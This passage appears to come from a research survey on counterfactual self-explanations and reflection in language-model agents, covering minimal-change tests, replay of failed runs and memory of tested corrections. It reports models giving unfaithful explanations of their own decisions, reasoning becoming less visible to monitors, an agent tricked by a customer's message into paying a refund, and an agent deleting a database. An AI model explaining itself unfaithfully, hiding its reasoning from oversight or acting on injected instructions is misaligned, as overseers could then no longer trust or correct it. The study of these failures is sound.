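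This explanation is valid if the fresh copy predicts a low risk at 110. It is minimal if no smaller change would have flipped the prediction. Suppose that the smallest change that works is a reduction to 125 (a threshold invented for illustration):

| Blood pressure the model names | Reduction | Fresh copy's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 25 | Low risk | Valid but not minimal |
| 125 | 10 | Low risk | Valid and minimal |
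| 130 | 5 | High risk | Not valid |

If the model gives 110 as the blood pressure that would have changed its answer, a doctor learns that blood pressure matters but not that a much smaller reduction would have been enough. Giving 130 would mislead the doctor, because the model's answer would not have changed at that value.

A model can also change several facts at once, so Mayne and colleagues needed a common scale. They divided the change in each fact by the range of values it could take, then averaged over all the facts. Their heart disease task had four facts, including blood pressure, which ranged from 110 to 180. On that scale, the reduction to 110 has a distance of (25 ÷ 70) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.09, and the reduction to 125 has a distance of about 0.04. The difference, about 0.05, is the excess distance.

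### Changes that are too large or too small

Mayne and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, three simple prediction tasks. The models had to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 from their age and education, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its size and rooms, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, and the researchers asked each model about every one, so they knew which changes would flip each decision. The test concerned only what the models would have answered, so it didn't matter whether their predictions were correct.

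In one prompt, the researchers asked for any revision that would change the model's answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to measure distance. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| Task | Request | Decision flipped | Average excess distance, if flipped | Exactly the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 89–100% | 0.06–0.16 | 0–20% |
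| Income | Smallest change | 10–67% | 0.01–0.03 | 4–32% |
| House prices | Any change | 78–100% | 0.30–0.42 | under 1% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 10–40% | 0.01–0.07 | 7–24% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 91–100% | 0.19–0.50 | under 1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 19–34% | 0.01–0.07 | 10–19% |

When the models could change anything, their changes nearly always worked but were far larger than necessary. In 46 percent of the cases where o3 had to raise a house's value above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house the task allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That answer is safe, but it gives almost no information about how small a change would have been enough for o3 to value the house above $1.5 million.

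When the models had to find the smallest change, they usually proposed one that didn't change their decision. The low excess distances in these rows are less impressive than they look, because they cover only the changes that worked, and a tiny change works only if the case was already close to the boundary. The last column is fairer because it counts every case. On average, the share of exact answers rose from 3 to 15 percent.

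It is hard to name the exact point at which a decision would change. Few people could name the floor area at which they would change their mind about a price. But a model that couldn't locate its boundary exactly could still have flipped its decision by proposing a change slightly larger than its estimate, and the models mostly didn't. The instruction to make the smallest change probably discouraged this. Rewording each prompt in twenty ways made little difference to the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the only model tested this way.

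Mayne and colleagues checked two other possible causes, unstable decisions and errors in calculating distances. Instability doesn't explain most of Llama's failures on the income task, since 91 percent of its unsuccessful changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the original question. Errors in calculating distances could explain some of the failures of the weaker models, which picked the closest of four houses only 58 to 72 percent of the time, but not those of o3, which always picked the right one.

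A better explanation is that the models weren't predicting their own answers. The researchers examined 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B and found reasoning about house prices in general, but no explicit consideration of how the model itself would answer for the revised house. When they gave it a six-step plan that told it to imagine seeing each revised house for the first time, its success rate rose only from 21 to 23 percent.

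In one failed trace, the model started with a 10,000-square-foot house and worked out that the smallest permitted change was to remove 500 square feet. It then reasoned that this might bring the price below $1.5 million because area was important. The model had chosen the smallest change before looking for a reason it would work.

### Larger models and human reasons

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with ordinary text. The researchers tested ten models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one statement followed from another, then made minimal edits meant to reverse their judgement.

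With the basic prompt, the largest Qwen model reversed 94 percent of its judgements on both tasks, while the smallest Llama model reversed 3 percent on the reviews and 22 percent on the statements. Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in size adds about 12 percentage points to the reversal rate. But most of that gain comes from the smaller models, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already reversed 92 and 95 percent on the two tasks.

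These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because reversing a film review takes little self-knowledge. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change almost any reader's judgement. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the original text survived, which doesn't show whether a smaller edit would have worked. In their sample exchange, a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging becomes one that calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Perhaps changing two of the three criticisms would have been enough.

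The study also compared the edits with passages that people had marked as evidence for the right judgement. Roughly 25 to 35 percent of the smallest models' edits fell inside those passages, compared with 50 to 60 percent for the largest models. This suggests that larger models are better at picking relevant words to edit, although the study doesn't report how often random edits would fall in the same passages.

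An edit that people find sensible may still misrepresent the model. In another version of the test, the model first listed the words that had decided its judgement and then changed only those. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, agreement with people rose from 54 to 60 percent and more of the text stayed unchanged, but the share of edits that reversed the model's judgement fell from 94 to 83 percent.

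Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that having a model list its reasons first lowers faithfulness, the share of edits that reverse the model's judgement, but their full results are more mixed. Compared with the basic prompt, listing reasons first raised that share in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task and lowered it in 9. But the 9 include every result for the three largest Qwen models, so a template that makes a capable agent list its reasons first could produce reflections that are more convincing but less accurate.

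### Do newer models know themselves better?

The Llama and Qwen models date from 2024, so that study is better evidence about size than about recent progress. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in a different way. Each model made a decision and explained it. Other models then predicted what it would decide in a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

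gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, for example, the gain would be 30 percent, because accuracy rose by 6 of the 20 points it could have risen. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so the explanations contained useful information about how the models decide. But an unrelated model could have supplied much of that information. Explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer produced gains only 2 to 4 points lower.

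Some explanations were badly misleading. In one scenario, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. For the frontier models, between 6 and 9 percent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. The larger proprietary models were not clearly better than the smaller ones.

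Neither 2026 study repeats the house-price test on the newest models, so they leave open whether those models would find the smallest change more often. There is some evidence that training can help models with the simpler question of whether a particular edit to a prompt would change what they had done. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked models this question, then ran the edit to check.

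In one of the researchers' cases, Gemma-3-27B made a real mistake while explaining code that included a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

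Training models on the results of such experiments made them better at predicting the effects of new edits, including edits to prompts from a different source. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. It may therefore be easier for models to learn to judge a proposed alternative than to come up with the right one themselves, as a reflection loop requires.

### From one decision to a failed run

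If agents reflect on failures the way these models explain decisions, they could name changes that are too broad to identify the error, or changes that would not have helped. The coding agent that had to keep each customer's most recent record might say, "If I had rewritten the whole function and checked it against every requirement." That would probably have worked, but it doesn't show that the agent had misunderstood "most recent". The agent might instead say, "If I had left the output unsorted," which is specific but would have changed nothing.

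The smallest change that works is not always the most useful one. Renaming two parameters would have prevented Gemma's mistake, but Gemma would learn more from "if I had worked through the arithmetic". A model could therefore score perfectly on these tests and still miss deep errors.

Flipping a decision also doesn't mean correcting it. In another sample exchange from Kalyvas and colleagues, a model wrongly answers that if an animal is running outside, a dog must be chasing a ball across a field. It changes the animal to a cat, and a fresh copy of the model answers no. The counterfactual is valid, but it doesn't expose the mistake in the first answer.

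The tests differ from reflection in other ways. They change the facts a model receives, such as a patient's blood pressure, whereas a reflecting agent needs to change its own conduct. The models also knew which answer they had to reach, while an agent that has failed may not know what success would look like. In a long task, one early change can alter everything the agent sees afterwards, so testing an alternative may mean rerunning the task from that point.

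An agent can evaluate some alternatives without predicting its own behavior. Whether "If I had gone to desk 1, I would have found the lamp" is true depends on where the lamp was, which the agent can look for in its log. But to evaluate "If I had reread the specification, I would have noticed the dates," the agent has to predict how it would have read the specification. Alternatives about a misread task or a wrong aim often require this kind of self-prediction, so poor self-prediction may make deep errors especially hard to diagnose.

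AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for earlier models. When such an agent reflects on a failure, it has less of a record to draw on, because it may never have written down the assumption that led to the mistake.

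## Replaying failed runs with one thing changed

An agent that writes "if I had checked the order first, the refund would have been correct" has made a claim that researchers can sometimes test. An executed counterfactual is an alternative that they test by changing one thing in a recorded run and running the rest again. The procedure has four steps:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's conversation to the point just before the step in question.
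2. Replace that step with the alternative.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, several times, because its choices are partly random.
4. Do the same with the original step left in place, and compare the success rates.

It is easy to skip the comparison, but without it a lucky second run looks like a correct diagnosis.

### How often a second run succeeds anyway

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs by teams of agents three times each. The agents failed 85 of the 162 new attempts, and failed 39 of the 54 tasks at least once. The researchers also gave the agents up to three fresh attempts at each of 536 tasks the agents had previously failed. The agents solved 6.9 percent of these with no feedback, 4.3 percent when they first reflected on their failed answer, and 3.7 percent with a separate critic. Reflection did not help here, although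 the agents saw only their final answer and not the steps that led to it.

In one task, agents had to find how often New Year's Eve had been snowy in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. The web pages they retrieved didn't contain the data. After reflection or criticism, agents reported that they couldn't determine the rate. Agents that tried again without either guessed 30 percent from general weather patterns, and the evaluator accepted the guess.

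Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract this kind of luck from the score:

causal repair = success rate with the new step − success rate with the original step replayed

One study used 62 failures by small models working in the simulated back office of an online shop, keeping only failures that the agents tended to repeat. Thirteen models then read each failed run and proposed one replacement action. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. Replaying the original action at a random step led to success 28 percent of the time, so raw success rates would have overstated how much every model's proposals helped.

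In one of these runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It paid the right refunds but sent an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43. After each rewrite, the agent succeeded in four or five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five when it sent the original email again. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead raised the last refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent failed all five times after that change, but succeeded three times out of five when it repeated the original refund. The larger refund introduced an error into a part of the run that had been correct, although "if I had refunded more" sounds plausible in a dispute about compensation.

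### The earliest step that could have saved the run

Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, define the decisive step formally, under the name "root cause". Suppose a failed run consists of steps s₁ to sₙ. Let R(j, s′) be the new run that results from keeping everything before step j, putting s′ in place of step j, and letting the model generate the rest again. The decisive step is then

k = min { j : some replacement s′ makes R(j, s′) succeed }

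Taking the earliest step that some replacement could fix avoids blaming a later one that only passed the error on.

Randomness causes a problem for this definition, which the agent that had to keep each customer's most recent record can illustrate. Suppose we replay its run ten times with each change and ten times without it. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Step | Replacement | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original step |
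|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the specification | Lists the files in the folder first | 3 | 3 |
| 2. Plans to overwrite earlier records | Plans to sort by date first | 9 | 0 |
| 3. Writes tests with the dates in order | Adds a test with the dates out of order | 2 | 0 |
| 4. Sorts the output alphabetically | Leaves the output unsorted | 0 | 0 |

Listing the files in step 1 has nothing to do with the failure. But some runs succeeded after that step was changed, because the agent sometimes reads "most recent" correctly when it starts again. Taken literally, the definition therefore picks step 1. A more useful version picks the earliest step where a replacement succeeds clearly more often than a replay of the original, which is step 2.

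Testing every step of a long run takes a lot of compute, so Zhu and colleagues narrow the search. They have the model attempt each problem until it has both succeeded and failed, and they use another prompt to map which steps depend on which. The search starts at the end of the successful run and works back to a step that both runs share. It then tests the steps where the failed run diverged. If no repair works, it moves further back.

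After five rounds, this method found a step whose repair led to success in 23 to 77 percent of failures, depending on the benchmark, compared with 5 to 46 percent for two earlier methods. The comparison is informative, but the absolute figures probably include some luck, because Zhu and colleagues kept only problems the model had solved at least once in eight attempts and didn't subtract the success rate of unchanged reruns. The search also starts near the end of the run and stops at the first repair that works, so it can miss an earlier step that meets the definition.

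They then trained a small model on the steps found this way and used it to advise Qwen3-8B. On 441 logic questions that Qwen had failed, the small model's advice led to a correct answer in 6.6 percent of cases, compared with 1.2 percent when Qwen identified its own faulty step. Both figures are low, but the small model had been trained only on mathematics.

### CausalFlow

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test the steps one at a time:

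1. A model proposes three small corrections to a step.
2. The system puts each correction in place and works out how the rest of the run would go.
3. The step counts as responsible if any of the three leads to success.
4. Among the corrections that work, the system keeps the one that changes the least text.

They report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (43 percent), but they ran the corrected version only for the programming tasks. For the other tasks, a language model judged what the result would have been.

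| Tasks | Failures | Repaired | How they determined the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 330 | 173 (52%) | A model's prediction |
| Programming (MBPP) | 488 | 201 (41%) | Running the code |
| Web questions (SealQA Hard) | 146 | 32 (22%) | A model's judgement |
| Medical browsing (MedBrowseComp) | 335 | 149 (44%) | A model's judgement |

So nearly two thirds of the repairs are not executed counterfactuals in the full sense. When people checked a sample from the two browsing benchmarks, they agreed with the model's verdict in 45 of the 51 cases they could decide. A bigger concern is that the model proposing corrections was given the right answer, which an agent reflecting on a real failure wouldn't normally have. The model was told not to use the answer directly, but without it, its proposals succeeded 21 points less often on the web questions and 6 points less often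 on the medical ones. They succeeded no less often on mathematics or programming.

Counting any success out of three also means that a correction can pass by luck. Bonagiri and colleagues report that between 68 and 84 percent of the steps they flagged had a correction that led to success. The figure should be 100 percent, since they define a flagged step as one with such a correction. Perhaps some of the corrections worked once and failed when checked again. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which tests how far back computer-use agents should go after an error, has a similar measure that requires only one successful continuation out of several.

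### Sharing the blame between two steps

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that replays failed runs without needing a corrected step. It keeps the run up to a given step, has the same agent make that decision again, and lets it continue. If the failure rate falls, the outcome depended on something from that step onwards. The software can also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the agent's history or switch to another model.

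Replaying a run from an early decision means making all the later decisions again too, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still clearly helps, and calls it the point of commitment. For example, a customer's message might trick a support agent into giving a refund. The agent decides to pay and then calls the refund tool. The point of commitment is the decision to pay, because deciding again there can still save the run, while the call only carries out that decision.

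Zhu and colleagues choose the earliest step that could have saved the run and Shah chooses the latest, so they can end up with different steps. In the customer-records run, the agent might occasionally write a test with the dates out of order and notice its mistake. If that happened often enough to measure, Shah would choose the tests, the agent's last chance to catch the error, rather than the plan that contained it.

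Neither rule works well when a failure needs two mistakes together. Shah built a simple causal model with three steps in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. Each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when repeated (the published total implies this figure). Repeating both would cut the failure rate from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so there is 0.91 of blame to share. Repeating the first step also repeats the second, which lowers the failure rate by 0.91, and repeating only the second lowers it by 0.70. Testing the steps one at a time therefore assigns 1.61 of blame in total, more than the 0.91 available.

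The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, solves this by averaging over the order in which the original mistakes return:

- If one mistake returns while the other step is still being repeated, the failure rate rises from 0.09 to 0.30, an increase of 0.21.
- If it returns after the other mistake is already in place, the rate rises from 0.30 to 1, an increase of 0.70.

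The average is 0.455 for each step. Shah's estimates were close, at 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for the irrelevant third step and a total of 0.909. But Shah validated the method only on synthetic models like this one, where the right answer was known in advance. It is still unknown whether the method finds the right steps in the runs of real agents.

### Fresh randomness and the original randomness

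All of these methods let the agent continue with new random choices. Strictly speaking, a counterfactual about a particular run should change one thing and keep everything else the same, including the original random choices. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for the text a language model generates.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), and a sampler picks one at random. In the Gumbel-max method, the sampler draws a random number u for every token from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest value of

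log(probability) + u

This gives each token the right chance of being picked, and it separates the model's preferences from the luck. To generate a counterfactual, Chatzi and colleagues edit the text, let the model compute new probabilities and reuse the old random numbers. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the original run drew 0.20 for A and 0.40 for B. (They use the first two pairs of probabilities as an example; the random numbers and the last row are invented.)

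| Probabilities of A and B | Score of A | Score of B | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (original run) | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.40 = −0.52 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.40 = −0.80 | A |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | −1.20 + 0.20 = −1.00 | −0.36 + 0.40 = 0.04 | B |

In the second row, the edit made A more likely, so the model still picks A. With fresh random numbers it would pick B three times in ten, and an observer might wrongly attribute the difference to the edit. Restarting the random number generator from the same seed isn't enough, because the model now receives part of the old output as input, so the random numbers no longer line up with the same tokens. Chatzi and colleagues instead store the generator's state at every token.

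In tests on two models with 8 billion parameters, the counterfactual text stayed closer to the original than freshly sampled text did. But the method assumes a particular sampler. Other samplers could produce exactly the same probabilities and yet give different counterfactuals, and we could not determine which is right by observing the model's text.

Fresh randomness is arguably the better choice for an agent in a reflection loop, because its next attempt will have fresh randomness too, so the replays should test whether a change usually helps. The original randomness matters more for finding out what went wrong in one particular run, such as one in which the agent deleted a database.

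Keeping the luck for each token can also preserve the wrong thing. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. What would it have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion? The token method makes "2" more likely, although the agent had been cautious. Their own method works in three steps:

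1. Label the original action by its meaning, here "cautious", and infer what that suggests about the agent's hidden tendencies.
2. Use this to predict the label of its action in the new situation.
3. Choose among the new actions that fit the label, according to how likely the agent was to take each of them anyway.

In one test, they changed GPT-2 XL so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 4 percent of cases with their method and 40 percent with the token method. They had chosen profession as the label to preserve, so this mostly shows that the method works as designed. A researcher who labelled the bear example "stays still" instead of "cautious" would get a different answer about the lion. The models were also small and the game was only an illustration, so the method remains untested on long agent runs.

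### Checking the restored state

A replay is only as reliable as the restored state it starts from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should replay the run with that thing changed, and should also report how closely the replay matches the original when nothing is changed. They call this second measurement a replay certificate, and they found none in the earlier methods they reviewed, including CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay.

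In their own test, the researchers saved and restored 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. The copies were identical to the originals according to a standard fingerprint check. But when a scripted agent continued from the copies, they diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states if tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 if tools failed 20 percent of the time. This happened because the snapshots didn't include the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the live run.

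Five copies of the same snapshot always agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The final grades never differed, which makes the result less alarming in practice. The scripted agent retried each tool until it worked, and no language model took part. A model that saw an extra error message might have changed its plan, but the experiment can't show how often.

Real services are harder to restore. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run. In four comparisons, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model the same request with the same seed, and the answers never matched. Canale and Soulis avoid much of this by using a deterministic environment and checking that every earlier result matches exactly. This makes their measurements more trustworthy, but their simulated shop is more predictable than most environments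 where agents work.

### Why replacing one step favours shallow answers

Even with perfect restoration, replacing one step tests some errors better than others. Correcting the action is enough if the agent typed the wrong amount, but if it misread the task, the misreading is still in its notes and may affect everything it does afterward.

Suppose the coding agent had also tested a list with the dates out of order and, because of its misreading, expected the last record in the list. If we replace only the function with a correct one, that test fails, and the agent may change the function back. If we replace only the test, the agent may decide that the new test is wrong. We could use Shapley values to divide the blame between the function and the test, but the misreading would get none unless it appears as a separate step.

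A researcher who accepts only single-step repairs might therefore find no cause for this failure, or pick a step near the end, where the agent has little left to get wrong. In Canale and Soulis's experiments, replacements at the final step succeeded 90 percent of the time when a model freely chose that step, because those runs lacked only one closing action. They also delete explanatory text from every replacement, since "a single replacement action cannot carry a plan". This prevents a model from giving the agent hints, but it also excludes sentences such as "most recent means the latest update date", which a good reflection would contain.

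A replacement can still give the agent information it lacked. Actions that made the agent read something it had skipped raised success by 41 points, nearly as much as redoing the faulty operation (47 points), although the two groups came from different failures. But when GPT-6.1 Sol supervised the same runs live, without knowing that they would fail, it mostly told the agent to read something, often early, and its interventions raised success by 31 points, compared with 45 when it diagnosed the finished runs. Canale and Soulis suggest that the agent can still repeat its mistake after an early reading.

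Bonagiri and colleagues conclude from their repairs that many agent failures are "localized rather than systemic". But they looked only for local repairs and found none for 57 percent of failures. Any systemic failures would be in that group, along with the web questions where the agent never found the information it needed. On the programming tasks, a simpler method that let the model rewrite its whole solution repaired 80 percent of failures, about twice as many as CausalFlow. Some of those failures may have needed a broader change, though the simpler method also had several rounds to find one.

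Researchers can avoid this bias if the agent writes its plan or its reading of the task as a separate step, because they can then replace that step like any other, as in the constructed table. This will be harder with newer models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Changing the plan, the history or the instruction

Researchers can also change more than one step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe several ways to change what an agent sees of its past without changing the environment. Researchers can correct the errors in the agent's history, attribute the same text to a different source, insert an error that never happened, or replace the history with harmless text of the same length.

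Changing a single step in a failed run could miss a cause that is spread over many steps. In an experiment with repeated social dilemmas, researchers replaced the record of earlier rounds with an invented record of cooperation, and one model's cooperation rate rose from 7 to 97 percent. The model's behaviour depended on the accumulated record, so changing any single round might have had little effect.

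Broader changes also have problems. If the agent's error altered files, a corrected history will no longer match the files the agent finds. A new instruction may help for reasons unrelated to the original mistake. It may also describe something only the user could have done, such as stating a rule directly in the office tasks that Lee and colleagues designed.

*AgentRewind* (2026) separates two of these factors by starting two copies of an agent from the same failed state. Both copies have to work out what the failed attempt had wrongly assumed or changed, but only one may return to an earlier point, so any difference between them should come from the chance to go back. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed a larger comparison, with eight versions of an agent's history, but have not run it.

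To test the deeper alternative fairly, researchers could add one sentence to the customer-records agent's notes before it plans: "'Most recent' means the latest update date." A control run would get an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If only the first sentence helps, the agent probably failed because it misread the task. The researchers could then keep the note and ask for each customer's most recent address, to see whether the agent applies the lesson to a new request.

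## Methods that change which alternatives agents consider

A replay can show whether an alternative would have worked, but someone has to propose the alternative first. An agent that only considers changing its last command won't discover that it misread the task, however many replays it runs. Several groups have tried to change which alternatives agents consider by rewording the reflection prompt, giving agents a memory of tested corrections, or training them further. Scores usually rose, but better alternatives often explain only part of the increase.

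### What reflection prompts ask for

Shinn and colleagues asked their household agent for a new plan that referred to actions it should have taken. Other researchers word the request differently. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) used a Reflexion agent as a comparison and asked it what strategy it had followed, why that strategy had failed and what to do instead. *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) has a coding agent discuss an important assumption or decision. *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (Parab, 2026) has a model read its own maths solution and ask, "What if this step is wrong?"

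| Prompt | What the agent writes about the past | What it writes about the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Shinn and colleagues | Counterfactual: actions it should have taken | A new plan |
| Chandra and colleagues | Causal explanation: its strategy and why that failed | Advice: what to do instead |
| Light and colleagues | Evidence about an assumption or decision, then a counterfactual: the correct one, if it was wrong | Signs that the lesson applies |
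| Parab | Counterfactual: how the reasoning would change if an early step were wrong | A different solution |

The prompt by Shinn and colleagues steers the agent towards single actions, while the one by Light and colleagues at least lets it question its reading of the task. Only Parab explicitly asks what would have followed from the change, the part of a counterfactual that people also tend to leave out.

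People who had to phrase their "if only" thoughts as advice named controllable changes far more often than people given the standard wording. Researchers don't seem to have tested this with agents. They could give an agent the same failed runs with each wording, sort the alternatives it generates by what they change, and replay the runs with those changes.

Some studies come close to testing whether the format of a reflection changes which alternatives an agent considers. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024) describes agents that responded to a wrong answer with keywords, general advice, an explanation of the error, ordered instructions or a full solution, and one that only tried again. The explanation covers what went wrong, while the advice and instructions cover what to do next time. Weatherhead and colleagues used three of these formats, and explanations did slightly better than the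 others. But an explanation differs from a list of keywords in many ways, and comparing scores doesn't show whether the agents thought of different alternatives.

Wording can also affect whether a model reconsiders at all. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-3B reached about 40 percent accuracy after an explicit cue to reflect and about 30 percent after a meaningless symbol such as "#". Gemma3-4B reached 59 percent and 34 percent. Both models are small, and accuracy doesn't measure what they reconsidered.

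Developers can also ask agents for prefactuals before anything has gone wrong. In *PreFlect* (2026), the agent looks for risks in its plan and revises the plan before acting. This directs its attention to the plan and could prevent irreversible damage, but the agent has to foresee the failure.

### Notes about mistakes and notes about strategies

Chandra and colleagues tested which kind of note most helps agents solve simulated physics puzzles. The agents place objects and watch what happens. After each batch of attempts, a model compares the successes with the failures and writes strategy notes on what to do and when, and mistake notes on what keeps going wrong, why, and how to correct it.

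In one mistake note, the agent had kept fine-tuning a setting even though small changes had erratic effects. According to the note, it had assumed the result would change steadily. The correction was to search by repeatedly halving the range. This alternative is deeper than "I should have tried 0.4" because it changes a belief and the method that followed from it, not just the setting's value.

The researchers then froze the notes and gave different parts of them to Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how many of 50 new versions of each puzzle the model solved, averaged over three evaluations.

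| Notes in the prompt | Harder puzzle | Easier puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 63% |
| Strategies and mistakes | 50% | 77% |
| Strategies only | 46% | 71% |
| Mistakes only | 17% | 75% |
| This puzzle's mistakes, the other puzzle's strategies | 9% | 28% |

The mistake notes were nearly enough on the easier puzzle. They barely helped on the harder one, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to its need for a multi-step strategy. An agent that knows its mistake doesn't always know what would have worked. The last row shows that extra text doesn't always help, since strategies from the wrong puzzle made the agent much worse on the easier one. With only two puzzles, the pattern may not be general.

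On another puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 percent of new versions without memory, 21 percent with Reflexion and 83 percent with the notes, but the agent with notes had practised on about 50 other versions. An agent that only retrieved records of its practice runs solved 63 percent, so practice accounts for most of the increase and the notes for about 20 points. GPT-6 Astra solved 92 percent of this puzzle's versions without memory and 100 percent with notes.

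### Testing small edits before storing them

Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, fill an agent's memory with executed counterfactuals. Their system works as follows:

1. When an action fails, the agent's model proposes up to four alternatives, each of which changes one part of the action.
2. The software runs each alternative from a copy of the original state and scores the result from 0 to 1.
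3. An alternative qualifies for storage if it beats the original action's score by more than 0.05.
4. The memory records both actions, their results and the condition under which the correction applies.
5. On a later task, the agent drafts an action before seeing any memory. A small trained program then picks one stored correction to show it, or none, and the agent can revise its draft.

In their example, a database query should find people aged at least 18 but uses "age > 18". The system tests "age >= 18", confirms that the result is correct, and stores the correction for requests that include the boundary value.

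With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average score across mathematics, coding, database queries and logic problems rose from 39.0 to 57.5 for a plain agent and from 47.8 to 56.0 for a Reflexion agent. Pu and colleagues then removed or scrambled parts of the system. The table shows the change in points from each agent's original score.

| Version | Plain agent | Reflexion agent |
|---|---|---|
| Store proposed corrections without testing them | +5.2 | +2.1 |
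| Test alternatives on the current task but store nothing | +7.1 | +3.4 |
| Test and store | +18.5 | +8.2 |
| Test and store, but show corrections at the wrong decisions | −1.1 | −0.9 |

Storing untested corrections, which is close to ordinary reflection, helped least of the three versions that helped. Testing more alternatives on the current task gave the agent extra attempts with feedback but produced less than half of the full gain. This is some of the best evidence that an agent benefits from having the right alternative at the right moment, not just from trying more often.

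Another of their controls is less useful. They had the model write five candidate actions and pick one without running any, and the plain agent's average fell to 37.5. This is little evidence of what an agent could do with five tested attempts. In a better control, for outside feedback, they gave verified results to ReasoningBank, an earlier memory system that stores general strategies, and compared it with COUNTERMEM at equal token budgets. ReasoningBank averaged 53.1 and COUNTERMEM 63.5, so access to a checker wasn't enough for ReasoningBank to match COUNTERMEM. It is hard to say what produced the gap because the two systems also differ in other ways.

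The stored conditions matter because a tested correction can still be wrong for the next request. If a user wants people *over* 18, the agent should not change "age > 18". On tasks designed to look similar but need a different answer, about 12 percent of the corrections the agent used made things worse. When Pu and colleagues removed the conditions, that share rose to 34 percent.

A condition can also make a small edit useful beyond the task that prompted it. The coding agent that misread "most recent" might need to change only one line, so that a new record replaces an old one only if its update date is later. If the agent stored that edit with the condition "the request asks for the most recent record", it would have the correct reading for the next task.

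But the system proposes changes only after it detects a failure, and the agent's own tests passed. Even with a better test, it might propose only one-line changes when the agent needs a different plan, a limitation of small edits that Pu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Questioning a step before knowing that it is wrong

Parab's method uses counterfactuals as training data. A model solves a maths problem, looks for the earliest step that is likely to be wrong, and works out how the solution would change. The prompt describes the model's own solution as "produced by another model". In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, similar relabelling made models flag more errors.

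The original solution and its alternatives form a group, and each receives a reward:

reward = correct + 0.7 × repaired − 0.2 × incoherent

"Repaired" is 1 if the original answer was wrong and the answer being scored is right. If the original is wrong and only one of two coherent alternatives is right, that alternative gets a reward of 1.7 and the other two solutions get 0, for an average of 0.57. Training makes the repaired solution more likely, because its reward is 1.13 above the average, and makes the other two less likely.

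Parab calls the method verifier-free, but the reward depends on the correct answer, so the model receives outside feedback throughout training, though it doesn't need any afterwards.

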